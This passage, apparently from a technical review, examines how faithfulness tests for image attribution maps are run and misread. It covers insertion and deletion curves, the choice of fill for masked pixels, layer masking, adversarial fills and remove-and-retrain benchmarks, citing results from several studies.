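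That study used text classifiers, whose AOPC limits varied widely. The upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be high for the first and low for the second. Normalising the scores changed the ranking of models but preserved the ranking of attribution methods within each model. If this carries over to images, raw areas are adequate for comparing maps of one network, but not for claiming that one network's maps are more faithful than another's.

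### When insertion and deletion disagree

In trained networks the conflict can be much larger than in the four-patch model. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested eleven existing attribution methods on 3,000 ImageNet photographs per network, replacing removed pixels with zero in both tests. These are some of the results for VGG16, a widely used image classifier:

| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | Difference |
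|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.486 | 0.101 | 0.385 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.351 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.328 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.264 |
| Plain gradient | 0.210 | 0.076 | 0.134 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.059 |

(Score-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights channels by their effect on the score, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.) The last three methods compute a separate gradient value for every pixel. Of all eleven methods, they had the three best deletion scores and the three worst insertion scores. The same was true for ResNet50 and for a dataset of bird photographs, except for one tie for third place in deletion.

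*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) found a similar split on ImageNet, where RISE had the best insertion score and LRP tied for the best deletion score. On small images of handwritten digits, the split nearly disappeared, as RISE tied for the best deletion score and came within 0.001 of the best insertion score.

Redundancy probably explains some of this, but not an insertion area of 0.098. If an image contains several copies of the same evidence, restoring any one of them should raise the probability quickly. For the area to be this low, the probability must have stayed close to zero along most of the curve for most images.

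A likelier reason is that Integrated Gradients ranks scattered single pixels highly. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues ran a deletion test in which they filled in the removed pixels from their surroundings. Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall in the score, but its curve then levelled off. Removing the 10% of pixels it ranked highest from a picture of a Swiss mountain dog eliminated most of the score, but the dog still looked almost intact. They write that the method had in effect built an adversarial example, an image with small changes that fool a network without altering what a person sees. Petsiuk and colleagues used large, smooth blobs for the random masks in RISE partly to avoid the same effect.

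Scattered pixels would lower both scores. In a deletion test, removing them leaves tiny holes throughout the photograph that confuse the network, which looks like success. In an insertion test, the map appears to fail because isolated pixels on a black canvas form no shapes or textures the network could recognise. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise concludes that both the lost information and the isolation of the masked pixels lower a deletion curve. The curve alone can't separate these two effects. Integrated Gradients' deletion score of 0.039 is therefore good evidence that VGG16 is sensitive to changes in those pixels, but weak evidence that they contain what it used to recognise the object. The insertion score of 0.098 is equally weak evidence that the map is wrong.

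*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favors deletion for a different reason. Deletion starts from the real image and insertion from an arbitrary blank one, so deletion tests the network closer to the input that the map is meant to explain. This is true of the first steps, but a full deletion curve ends on the same kind of blank image. The researchers also found that sharper maps do better in deletion and more spread-out maps do better in insertion, because a spread-out map brings in secondary evidence sooner. When they changed the grid on which their method computes its maps, a coarser grid improved insertion and a finer one improved deletion. Their method did best in the deletion benchmark, so they benefit from preferring it, but the grid result gives a reason to distrust either score on its own.

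Across the eleven methods on VGG16, insertion scores span 0.389 and deletion scores only 0.091, so insertion largely determines how the methods rank on the difference between the two areas. Integrated Gradients ranks last on the difference despite having the best deletion score. Reports should therefore give both areas even if they also give the difference.

### Pixels, patches or segments

One way to check whether scattered pixels affect the result is to add up the same map's values within small squares, rank the squares by their totals and repeat the test. If a method's lead in deletion disappears, the lead probably came from the pattern of holes left by removing scattered pixels. Using squares lowers the test's resolution, so a map that correctly separates a thin whisker from the fur behind it scores no higher for doing so if both fall in the same square.

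Segments are an alternative to squares. Software such as SLIC groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so the segments tend to follow the edges of objects. A single segment is then less likely to mix object and background, but the outline of the removed segments can reveal the object's shape to the network.

Many attribution methods use patches or segments themselves, and this affects their scores. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, recombined the components of several masking-based methods into more than 300 versions. They scored each version by the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. With thousands of random masks per image, four formulas for turning the network's responses into attributions scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. Using only 50 masks lowered the RISE formula's score from 25.6% to 16.0%. The way they divided the image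 also affected the score, and attributions that faded towards the edges of a segment scored significantly higher on average than those that gave every pixel in it the same value. A difference between two methods' published scores may therefore be due more to their segments and masks than to the formulas they are named after.

Equal values also create ties in the order of removal. Pihlgren and Främling divided the image into about 49 segments and tested ten versions of it, from unmasked to fully masked, so each step removed roughly five and a half segments. If all pixels in a segment have the same value, the map doesn't determine which half of the sixth segment to remove first, so they used an arbitrary but fixed order. An experimenter can avoid the problem by removing whole segments, or measure its effect by breaking the ties at random several times.

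### How many steps, and where to stop

Removing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time takes 50,176 runs of the network for each map. Steps of 10% take ten, plus one for the clean image, but they can miss how early the score falls. Suppose the score falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 1% of pixels removed for one map and over the first 10% for another. The true deletion areas are 0.005 and 0.05, but with steps of 10% the trapezoid rule gives 0.05 for both. It makes sense to use small steps at the start of the curve and larger ones later, as long as the area calculation accounts for the unequal widths.

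Which map does better can depend on where the test stops. In the four-patch model, a map that ranks the collar first is ahead after one step, but the map that ranks both ears first is ahead after two. The leading map also changed during Ancona and colleagues' test of a trained network on a handwritten zero.

Studies differ widely in how much of the image the tests cover. *RISE* runs both tests over the whole image, while Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7% in 2015 because they cared only about how a map orders the most relevant regions. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), other studies have stopped at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) computes the areas up to any chosen fraction.

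The area under the early part of the curve is suited to testing the claim that the map's brightest regions drove the prediction, and it avoids images that are mostly mask. The area under the full curve tests the whole ranking, including the order of regions that hardly affect the prediction. Either is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before seeing the results. Plotting the full curve lets readers check whether another stopping point would have favoured a different map.

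### What the average hides

A mean deletion area of 0.20 could come from a map that scores 0.20 on every image, or from one that scores 0.10 on four images out of five and 0.60 on the fifth. A user of the second map would want to know that it does much worse on some images.

Scores often vary this much between images. Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top 10% of pixels in each image, filled in the rest from the surroundings and measured the probability of the target class. For Integrated Gradients on a vision transformer, the mean was 51%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Because probabilities can only range from 0% to 100%, a spread that large means that many images were far from the mean. The top tenth of the pixels must have been almost enough for the prediction on some images and nearly useless on others. Their own method had a higher mean, 74%, but its standard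 deviation was still 24 points.

The experimenter has already computed an area for every image, so examining the individual results requires no further runs of the network. A histogram of the areas shows whether the failures form a separate group, and looking at the worst images may show what they have in common, such as several copies of the object or a low clean score. When comparing two methods, the experimenter should subtract their areas image by image before averaging. This removes variation in image difficulty that affects both methods equally, and it shows on how many images the method with the worse average did better.

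Areas under the curve from different publications are rarely comparable. Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE beat Grad-CAM in insertion on ResNet50, by 0.727 to 0.677. In Zhang and McMillan's tests on the same type of network, Grad-CAM beat RISE by 0.563 to 0.480. One known difference is that the first test inserted pixels into a blurred image and the second into a blank one. Zhang and McMillan list other differences that change the scores, including the selection of images, the target class, the preprocessing and the number of steps, so they recomputed every method's score under one protocol.

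### A protocol to copy

*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) reports its test in a way that addresses most of these concerns. It introduces an attribution method for VMamba, an image classifier that reads a picture as four long sequences, and compares the method with existing ones such as MambaLRP, a version of LRP. Kakati and Puhan split 2,000 ImageNet photographs in half, chose all settings on the first half, and ran the final comparison on the second. They chose the settings using the smaller of two VMamba networks and kept them unchanged for the larger one.

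The target score was the logit of the predicted class. They ranked pixels by absolute attribution, removed them in steps of 10%, both most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), and measured the area between the two curves. Before looking at the second half of the images, they chose replacement with the mean colour as the main test. They compared methods image by image with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, corrected for testing two networks, and computed confidence intervals from 10,000 random resamplings. They also decided in advance to count any difference within 0.10 either way as a tie.

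The steps are coarse, and ranking by absolute size has the drawback described earlier. But readers can see what the researchers decided beforehand and how much the result depends on those decisions. In the main test, the new method beat MambaLRP on both networks. When Kakati and Puhan repeated the test using blurred replacement with the same maps and images, they could show only that the new method was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger one.

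## Choosing what replaces the masked region

Kakati and Puhan's two results show that the outcome of a masking test can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Most networks can't process an image with a hole in it, so the experimenter has to fill it. The score may then fall because the evidence is gone, or because the filled image is out of distribution, meaning unlike the network's training images.

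The second effect can outweigh the first. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered photographs with black squares of 16 by 16 pixels and plotted ResNet-50's accuracy against the share of squares covered. The area under the curve was 0.340 when they covered the most salient squares first and 0.181 when they covered squares at random. A lower area normally indicates a better ranking, so the random order appeared much better at finding what the network relied on. They attribute this to scattered black squares looking like a maze or a crossword, both of which are ImageNet classes, while the most salient squares lie close together and form a single dark area.

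The effect of a mask can be divided into three parts: the loss of content, the new colour, and the shape of the mask. A masking test should measure only the effect of losing the content.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this distortion in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out patches for ResNet-50, but for the transformer they dropped the same patches from the sequence it processes, leaving nothing in their place.

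Blacking out half of the patches at random concentrated ResNet-50's predictions in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with only a quarter of the image black, most of its changed predictions were unrelated to the original ones. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. The vision transformer usually kept its original prediction or switched to a related class.

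The bias also affected a test of explanations from LIME, an attribution method that randomly switches image regions on and off and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues removed the regions ranked highest by each of four maps: the network's own LIME map, one from the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random map. Removing these regions changed ResNet-50's answers at about the same rate for all four maps. For the transformer, its own map had the largest effect, while the random map and ResNet-50's map had little effect.

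The test may have failed to detect good maps on ResNet-50, or the LIME maps may have been bad, since LIME also has to fill the regions it switches off. There is also evidence for the second cause. When the researchers ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top regions for any two colours agreed hardly more than those of random maps.

### Colours, noise and blur

A constant colour is the simplest replacement. It removes the content completely and gives the same result every time, but it misses evidence that already has that colour, such as black pixels when the fill is black. If a linear model gives pixel $i$ the weight $w_i$, replacing its value $x_i$ with $b$ changes the score by $w_i(b-x_i)$, which is zero when $x_i=b$, however large the weight.

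A fill reported as "zero" can also be either black or grey, depending on whether the zeros are written before or after preprocessing. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues use the standard ImageNet preprocessing, which subtracts 0.485 from the red channel and divides the result by 0.229. After this step, zero is the mean colour, a grey, and black is about −2.1 in the red channel. Stassin and colleagues compared black, white and two kinds of random values and found that the fill had a significant effect on the scores.

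Masking with the mean colour usually disturbs the network less than masking with black. For randomly placed squares on ResNet-50, Balasubramanian and Feizi measured an area of 0.240 with grey and 0.181 with black. But their best method, which adds no colour, reached 0.577, so grey still disturbed the network badly.

How badly a fill disrupts a network depends on the network's training. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two differently trained versions of ResNet-50. The standard version quickly lost confidence as mean-coloured segments covered the image. The version trained on heavily altered images stayed confident in the right answer when much of the image was covered. An experimenter therefore can't tell whether a fill is neutral by looking at it.

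Random noise avoids matching any one object's colour, but it adds its own texture, and the experimenter has to repeat the test to average out the randomness. Jain and colleagues found that giving each masked pixel a random colour produced much the same bias as making the pixels black.

Blurring keeps the rough colours and avoids hard edges, and it reduced the bias in experiments, but the contents of fully blurred photographs were still roughly recognisable. If a region matters but the score hardly falls when it is blurred, the blur may have left the evidence in place. Running the network on fully blurred images tests for this. If its accuracy stays well above chance, the blur is too weak to count as removal.

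### Painting in something plausible

A more natural image needs a fill that fits its surroundings. Blücher and colleagues describe the options with one formula. If $x_S$ is the part of the image that stays visible, the score of the masked image is an average over possible fills $z$:

$$s(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[s(x_S,z)\right]$$

The distribution $q$ may or may not depend on the visible part of the image. It doesn't when the masked region is filled with the same region from a random training photograph. Each pasted piece is natural by itself but doesn't fit the rest of the picture, and the network's confidence fell steeply. Inpainting makes $q$ depend on the visible part. Simple inpainting extends the surrounding colours into the gap, while a diffusion model, a trained image generator, can add new objects and textures.

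To compare fills, Blücher and colleagues masked random segments and tracked the probability of the original class. They call the area under the resulting probability curve the R-OMS score (for "reference-out-of-model-scope") and treat a high score as a sign that the fill itself does little to disrupt the network's predictions. The diffusion fill consistently scored highest. The choice of fill affected the score more than the model or the number or shape of the segments.

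But a high R-OMS score could also mean that the fill has restored the evidence. A perfect copy of the missing region would get the highest score but be useless for a masking test. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise this objection with the example of a dog's snout. If most of the dog is still visible, a good generator will probably paint another snout. The test then measures what the snout adds beyond what the rest of the picture implies, which may be very little even if the network relies on snouts.

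The generator can also add evidence for something else. If it replaces a dog with a duck, the probability of "dog" falls partly because the picture now contains a duck. Averaging over several fills reduces this problem, but each fill adds computation. The generator also has to suit the images. *IBO* (2024), for example, uses a diffusion model to fill in masked tissue in microscope images of tumours.

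Simple inpainting takes less compute and is less likely to introduce a new object, but it doesn't prevent every artefact. Samek and colleagues used it in their 2020 deletion test, and removing scattered pixels still produced artefacts that caused the network to misclassify images.

### Leaving the region out

A vision transformer can process an image with patches missing, so the experimenter does not need to fill the masked region. The model first turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the patch's position. The experimenter can delete the masked patches' tokens before the later layers run, and the remaining tokens keep their positions. Another method, attention masking, leaves the sequence at full length but blocks the unmasked tokens from drawing on the masked ones.

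A shortened sequence may itself be out of distribution. To check this, Jain and colleagues trained another transformer with half of its patches missing, and it responded to missing patches in much the same way as the original. Blücher and colleagues found that dropping tokens had similar effects on a transformer's output and internal activations to filling the masked region with a diffusion model. These two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence that neither distorts the result much.

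The main limitation of dropping tokens is that when a mask covers only part of a patch, the experimenter has to drop or keep the whole patch. Jain and colleagues dropped it. The comparison with ResNet-50 also overstates the benefit of dropping tokens, because the transformer was much less biased than ResNet-50 even with blacked-out pixels, though dropping the tokens reduced its bias further.

Convolutional networks slide filters across a complete grid, so they have no tokens to drop. Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking approximates the same idea by carrying the mask through the network. At each filter layer, the method does the following:

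1. Set the masked cells to zero.
2. Fill a narrow band just inside the mask with the average of the neighbouring visible cells, working inwards until the band is as wide as the filter.
3. Apply the filter as usual.
4. Shrink the mask to match the output, counting an output cell as visible if any of its inputs was visible.

For a layer $g$ with filters of width $k$, an input $x$ and a mask $m$ (1 for visible, 0 for masked), this gives

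$$g_{k,m}(x,m)=\big(g_k(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x,m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

The band prevents edge-detecting filters from responding to the border of the mask. Near the end of the network, the method averages each channel over the visible cells only, instead of over the whole grid as an ordinary model does.

With layer masking, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70% when half of the squares were missing at random. Removing the most salient squares first also gave a smaller area (0.484) than removing squares at random (0.577), restoring the expected order. Balasubramanian and Feizi also computed LIME maps with black, grey and layer masking, then covered each map's top 20 squares with grey. Accuracy fell to 70% for the maps made with black, 61% for grey and 33% for layer masking. Using grey in the test should have favoured the maps made with grey, so the larger drop for layer masking is good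 evidence that it improved the maps.

Layer masking keeps the trained weights but changes the calculation in nearly every layer, so the result applies to a modified network. The modification also has to work correctly for every type of layer in the model.

### What the outline gives away

Cutting sunglasses out of a photograph leaves a hole in the shape of sunglasses. The network may still classify the photograph as "sunglasses" because of the hole's shape, an effect called mask-shape leakage. The experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the network relied on the face or the background.

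Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether a mask's outline helps a network identify the object underneath. They took photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, covered the main object exactly along its outline, and measured the accuracy. Then they cut the mask into quarters and moved each one to the opposite corner, which kept the covered area the same but destroyed the outline. If the outline helps the network, accuracy should be higher with the intact mask.

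On average, layer masking had the lowest accuracy of the three methods with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one, which suggests that it leaked the least. For sunglasses and obelisks, the intact mask reduced accuracy much less with a black or grey fill than with layer masking. Some of this difference is due to colour, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey. The fill colour can also lower accuracy. With a black fill, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, which made the bird's surroundings seem less informative than they were.

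Breaking up the mask also uncovers part of the object, so the difference between the two masks doesn't measure leakage alone. But the comparison between fills is more trustworthy, because all of them used the same pair of masks.

Training on partly covered images doesn't fully solve the problem. A ResNet-50 trained with grey patches performed well with grey fills, but its results for classes such as sunglasses suggested that it still used the mask's outline.

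For guided masks, leakage penalizes precise maps. A map that traces the object exactly produces a mask with the object's outline, which may keep the score high after deletion. A vaguer map covers the same object with a blob that reveals less of its shape. Using rectangles instead of outlines reduces leakage, but a rectangle may also hide something that should stay visible, such as the nose under the sunglasses.

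### Four replacements on one breast MRI model

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested how much the choice of replacement affects a comparison of attribution methods. They used 1,022 MRI samples from the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge 2025, each showing one breast and labelled as no lesion, benign or malignant. They split the samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. In their model, a pretrained vision transformer extracts features from each slice of a scan, and a second transformer combines the slices' features into probabilities for the three classes.

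Of the seven attribution methods, last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention weights, so each produces the same map for every class. The other five, Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, also use gradients of a particular class's score.

For each map, the researchers removed the patches in steps of 5% and measured the area under the confidence curve. They used four replacements: black, white, the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking. These are the deletion areas for the class-specific maps, where lower is better:

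| Ranking | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Both versions of GMAR have the same areas to three decimal places. The study's main results for attention masking give them as 0.445 and 0.447 instead of 0.412, without explaining the difference.)

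Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with a black fill, where their confidence intervals overlap. An experimenter who used only black would have concluded that none of these maps was better than chance. With the black fill, the areas under the curve are all close to one third, about what a three-class model would produce if the first few black patches made its output almost independent of the rest of the scan.

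Poolpol and colleagues attribute the weak separation under fixed-intensity fills to out-of-distribution artefacts and recommend attention masking. But the lowest-intensity fill is also constant within each scan, and with it Grad-CAM leads by 0.153, nearly as much as with attention masking. The main problem with "black" was probably its extreme value. They set black ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans, and white ten above the mean. Their result is strong evidence against such extreme values but much weaker evidence against constant fills in general.

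The ranking of the methods also changed with the replacement, but Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with all four replacements. The differences between these two were small compared with their confidence intervals. The replacement mainly affected how much the maps differed from chance.

A deletion test follows one class, which favours maps made for that class over maps that don't depend on the class. Poolpol and colleagues therefore made class-agnostic versions of the gradient-based methods by averaging their maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than last-layer attention (0.407) and attention rollout (0.413). Its insertion area fell from 0.637 to 0.528, below the two attention maps (0.562 and 0.565). Much of Grad-CAM's lead over the attention maps seems to come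 from using a map made for the tested class. Averaging and taking absolute values may also have damaged the maps in other ways, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The model classified only 57% of the test samples correctly, though it was better at separating malignant samples from the rest (an AUC of 0.81). Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should describe a model accurately regardless of how well the model performs. They are right, but results from one mediocre model and a small test set are weak evidence about which method would do best on a stronger model.

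### Adversarial values

Another approach is to change the pixels so slightly that the image looks the same, but in the direction that hurts the prediction most. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, add or subtract 1 from every pixel value on the usual scale of 0 to 255:

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{255}$$

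Here $L$ is the loss, which rises as the probability of the class falls. The test starts from the fully changed image and restores the original pixels in the order set by the map. If the map is good, the score should recover quickly.

They compared this test with deletion and insertion on 15 combinations of datasets and convolutional networks, using 14 attribution methods, a random map and an edge detector. Their test ranked the random map last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 cases. Deletion with a black fill ranked the random map last in only two cases and the edge detector second to last in only three. On average, it also gave the random map a better score (0.302) than Grad-CAM (0.310), where lower is better. Their test ranked the methods somewhat more consistently across the 15 cases, with an average rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for deletion and 0.43 for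 insertion into a blurred image.

As further support for their test, Nieradzik and colleagues report that the score rose or stayed level in 97% of steps, compared with about 65% for the other tests. This argument is less convincing, because restoring real evidence against a class should lower that class's score.

A more serious concern is that the test may favour gradient-based maps. For a small change to a set of pixels $S$, the loss rises by approximately

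$$\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i=\varepsilon\sum_{i\in S}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the absolute gradients. As far as the approximation holds, the best map for this test is therefore one that ranks pixels by absolute gradient. The results fit this prediction. SmoothGrad came first with 0.562 and the plain gradient second with 0.544, while no other method exceeded 0.496. In insertion with a blurred background, however, the plain gradient came last of the 14 methods. The checks with a random map and an edge detector can't reveal that a test favors gradient-based maps, because neither uses the network's gradients.

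Also, the test finds the pixels where tiny changes do the most harm, which need not be the pixels that contain the evidence. A network might recognise a dog by its face and still be easy to fool with small changes to the grass.

Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, use larger adversarial changes within an ordinary masking test. Their method, Adversarial Information Masking, first makes an adversarial copy $x^{\text{adv}}$ of the whole image. It starts from slight random noise and takes ten steps that each increase the loss, keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The researchers set this distance so that the network's accuracy on complete adversarial copies is about chance. The masked image then combines the original and the copy:

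$$x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the pixels to replace and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

They compared this adversarial fill with a zero fill and with interpolation from neighbouring pixels (an extension of ROAD, which the next section covers) on images, audio and brain recordings. Their first check ranked features at random and measured the area between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant features first. The area should be zero. On images, it averaged 0.000 for the adversarial fill, −0.001 for the zero fill and 0.022 for interpolation.

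A random ranking averages zero with any fill, including one that makes the image unrecognisable, so a value near zero doesn't show that the fill is neutral. A large value for a random ranking can reveal too few repetitions or a fault in the procedure.

The drop in accuracy under a random ranking is more informative. On images, a random ranking gave an average normalised drop of 0.763 with the zero fill, against 0.843 for the best attribution method. The gap was much wider with the adversarial fill (0.527 against 0.728) and wider still with interpolation (0.535 against 0.800), which makes it easier to distinguish a good map from chance.

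Hsieh and colleagues also ranked the attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant features first and once by removing the least relevant first, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. The adversarial fill had the highest agreement in 30 of 48 configurations. In the nine image configurations, it had the highest agreement in five and interpolation had the highest in four, including all three ImageNet networks. With the zero fill, the correlation between the two rankings was negative in six of the nine image configurations, meaning that methods that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other.

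High agreement doesn't prove that a test is good, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. A fill that leaves evidence behind can also produce stable rankings, and redundant evidence alone can cause disagreement, as in the four-patch model.

There is little sign that the adversarial fill favours gradient-based maps on images. The best method was a variant of Grad-CAM, with an area between the curves of 0.538. Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient by 0.171 with the adversarial fill, almost the same as with interpolation (0.170). The larger changes are a likely reason, since a gradient taken at the original image is a less reliable guide to the effect of large changes. The concern is stronger for audio waveforms, where the absolute gradient came first with the adversarial fill and Integrated Gradients came first with the other two fills.

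### Why rankings change and what restores agreement

Blücher and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement can change a ranking of attribution methods. Using 100 ImageNet photographs, they ranked the same methods in 40 set-ups, which combined five replacements, four segment counts and two networks. Removing the most relevant segments first (MoRF) produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) produced 23.

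Some of these rankings were nearly opposite. With pieces of other training photographs as the fill, Integrated Gradients ranked above LRP and the plain gradient in MoRF removal but below both in LeRF removal. With a diffusion fill, it ranked last of the three in MoRF and first in LeRF. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a set-up in which it ranks first.

Much of the explanation lies in how quickly a random ranking lowers the score. Let $R$ be the area under the random curve, which is the R-OMS score, and let $A$ be the area for the map under test, with scores between 0 and 1. The map's advantage over chance is

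$$R-A_{\text{MoRF}}\le R,\qquad A_{\text{LeRF}}-R\le 1-R$$

With a harsh fill, $R$ might be 0.1. Even a perfect map could then beat chance by at most 0.1 in MoRF removal, so small artefacts can decide the ranking. In LeRF removal, it could beat chance by up to 0.9. A mild fill reverses this pattern. In the experiments, MoRF rankings agreed best when $R$ was high, and LeRF rankings agreed best at medium values of $R$.

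Adding the two advantages cancels $R$ and leaves $A_{\text{LeRF}}-A_{\text{MoRF}}$, the area between the curves from the previous section. Ranking the methods by this area reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The scores also varied less across the 40 set-ups. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 for its advantage in MoRF removal and 0.013 for its advantage in LeRF removal.

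Blücher and colleagues conclude that a fill that takes little compute is good enough when the test uses both orders. Their results support this for ranking methods, at least on the two networks they tested. But the 40 set-ups could agree on a wrong ranking, and we can't tell from a stable difference between two curves whether a particular region held evidence or masking it merely disturbed the network.

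An attribution method that uses masking has a further advantage if its fill matches the one in the test. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several fills and tested them all with simple inpainting. The values computed with the matching fill scored 0.47, and those computed with the worst mismatch scored 0.40, still above LRP at 0.35. Matching could change the ranking when methods score closer together, so a fair comparison should include at least one fill that none of the methods uses.

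For a transformer, the best default is to drop patches or mask them from attention, as long as whole patches are precise enough. For a convolutional network, every option has a serious weakness, so it is safer to run the test with two fills that fail in different ways. The mean colour removes all the content but can look strange, while inpainting looks more natural but can restore what was removed. If masking a region lowers the score much more than masking other regions does, and this holds for both fills, neither weakness alone is likely to explain the result. If it holds only for the mean colour, the experimenter can't yet tell whether the region held evidence that the inpainting restored or whether the grey patch itself disrupted the network's output.

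## Retraining or adapting the model before measuring

A better fill makes masked images less strange to the network, and so does training the network on them. After this training, a drop in accuracy is less likely to come from unfamiliar grey patches, but the network being tested is no longer the one the attribution map explains.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known test of this kind, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). To test one attribution method, the experimenter does the following:

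1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace the 10% of pixels that its map ranks highest with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks at each level because training is partly random.

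A map is considered better if accuracy falls sooner as its top-ranked pixels are removed. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet, Food-101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (birds). They also ran a reverse version that keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, but the methods' scores hardly differed on it. The two versions together required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks, five per dataset.

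They justify retraining with a test in which they removed pixels at random. Removing 90% of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, but the original network could not use it.

The retrained networks' accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed is below. A lower value is better.

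| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

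The three basic methods did worse than chance, and worse than a filter that marks edges without using the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than chance. Squaring a single map without averaging brought it only slightly above chance.

### Informative in the data or used by the network

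The main objection to ROAR is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which may use different features from the original. Suppose every dog photograph shows two ears and the original network uses only the left one. A correct map marks the left ear, and masking it would ruin the original network's prediction. But a network retrained on photographs with the left ear masked will learn to use the right ear, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. A map that marks both ears gets a better score, even though the original network doesn't use the right ear.

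Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original, but they defend the test. If accuracy drops, they argue, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it doesn't, either the pixels were uninformative or the same information exists elsewhere in the image. They test several levels of removal because, if the information is redundant, accuracy should drop sharply at the level where the last copy is removed.

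The first part of this reply is plausible, since networks of the same design trained on similar data tend to learn similar things. The second part is weaker, because a late drop in accuracy shows that the data contained copies but not which copy the original network used. Their own result with a random ranking also suggests that redundancy is normal in photographs, since a tenth of the pixels was enough for 63.53% accuracy.

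They also tested ROAR on artificial data, where each example has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},\qquad y=(z>0)$$

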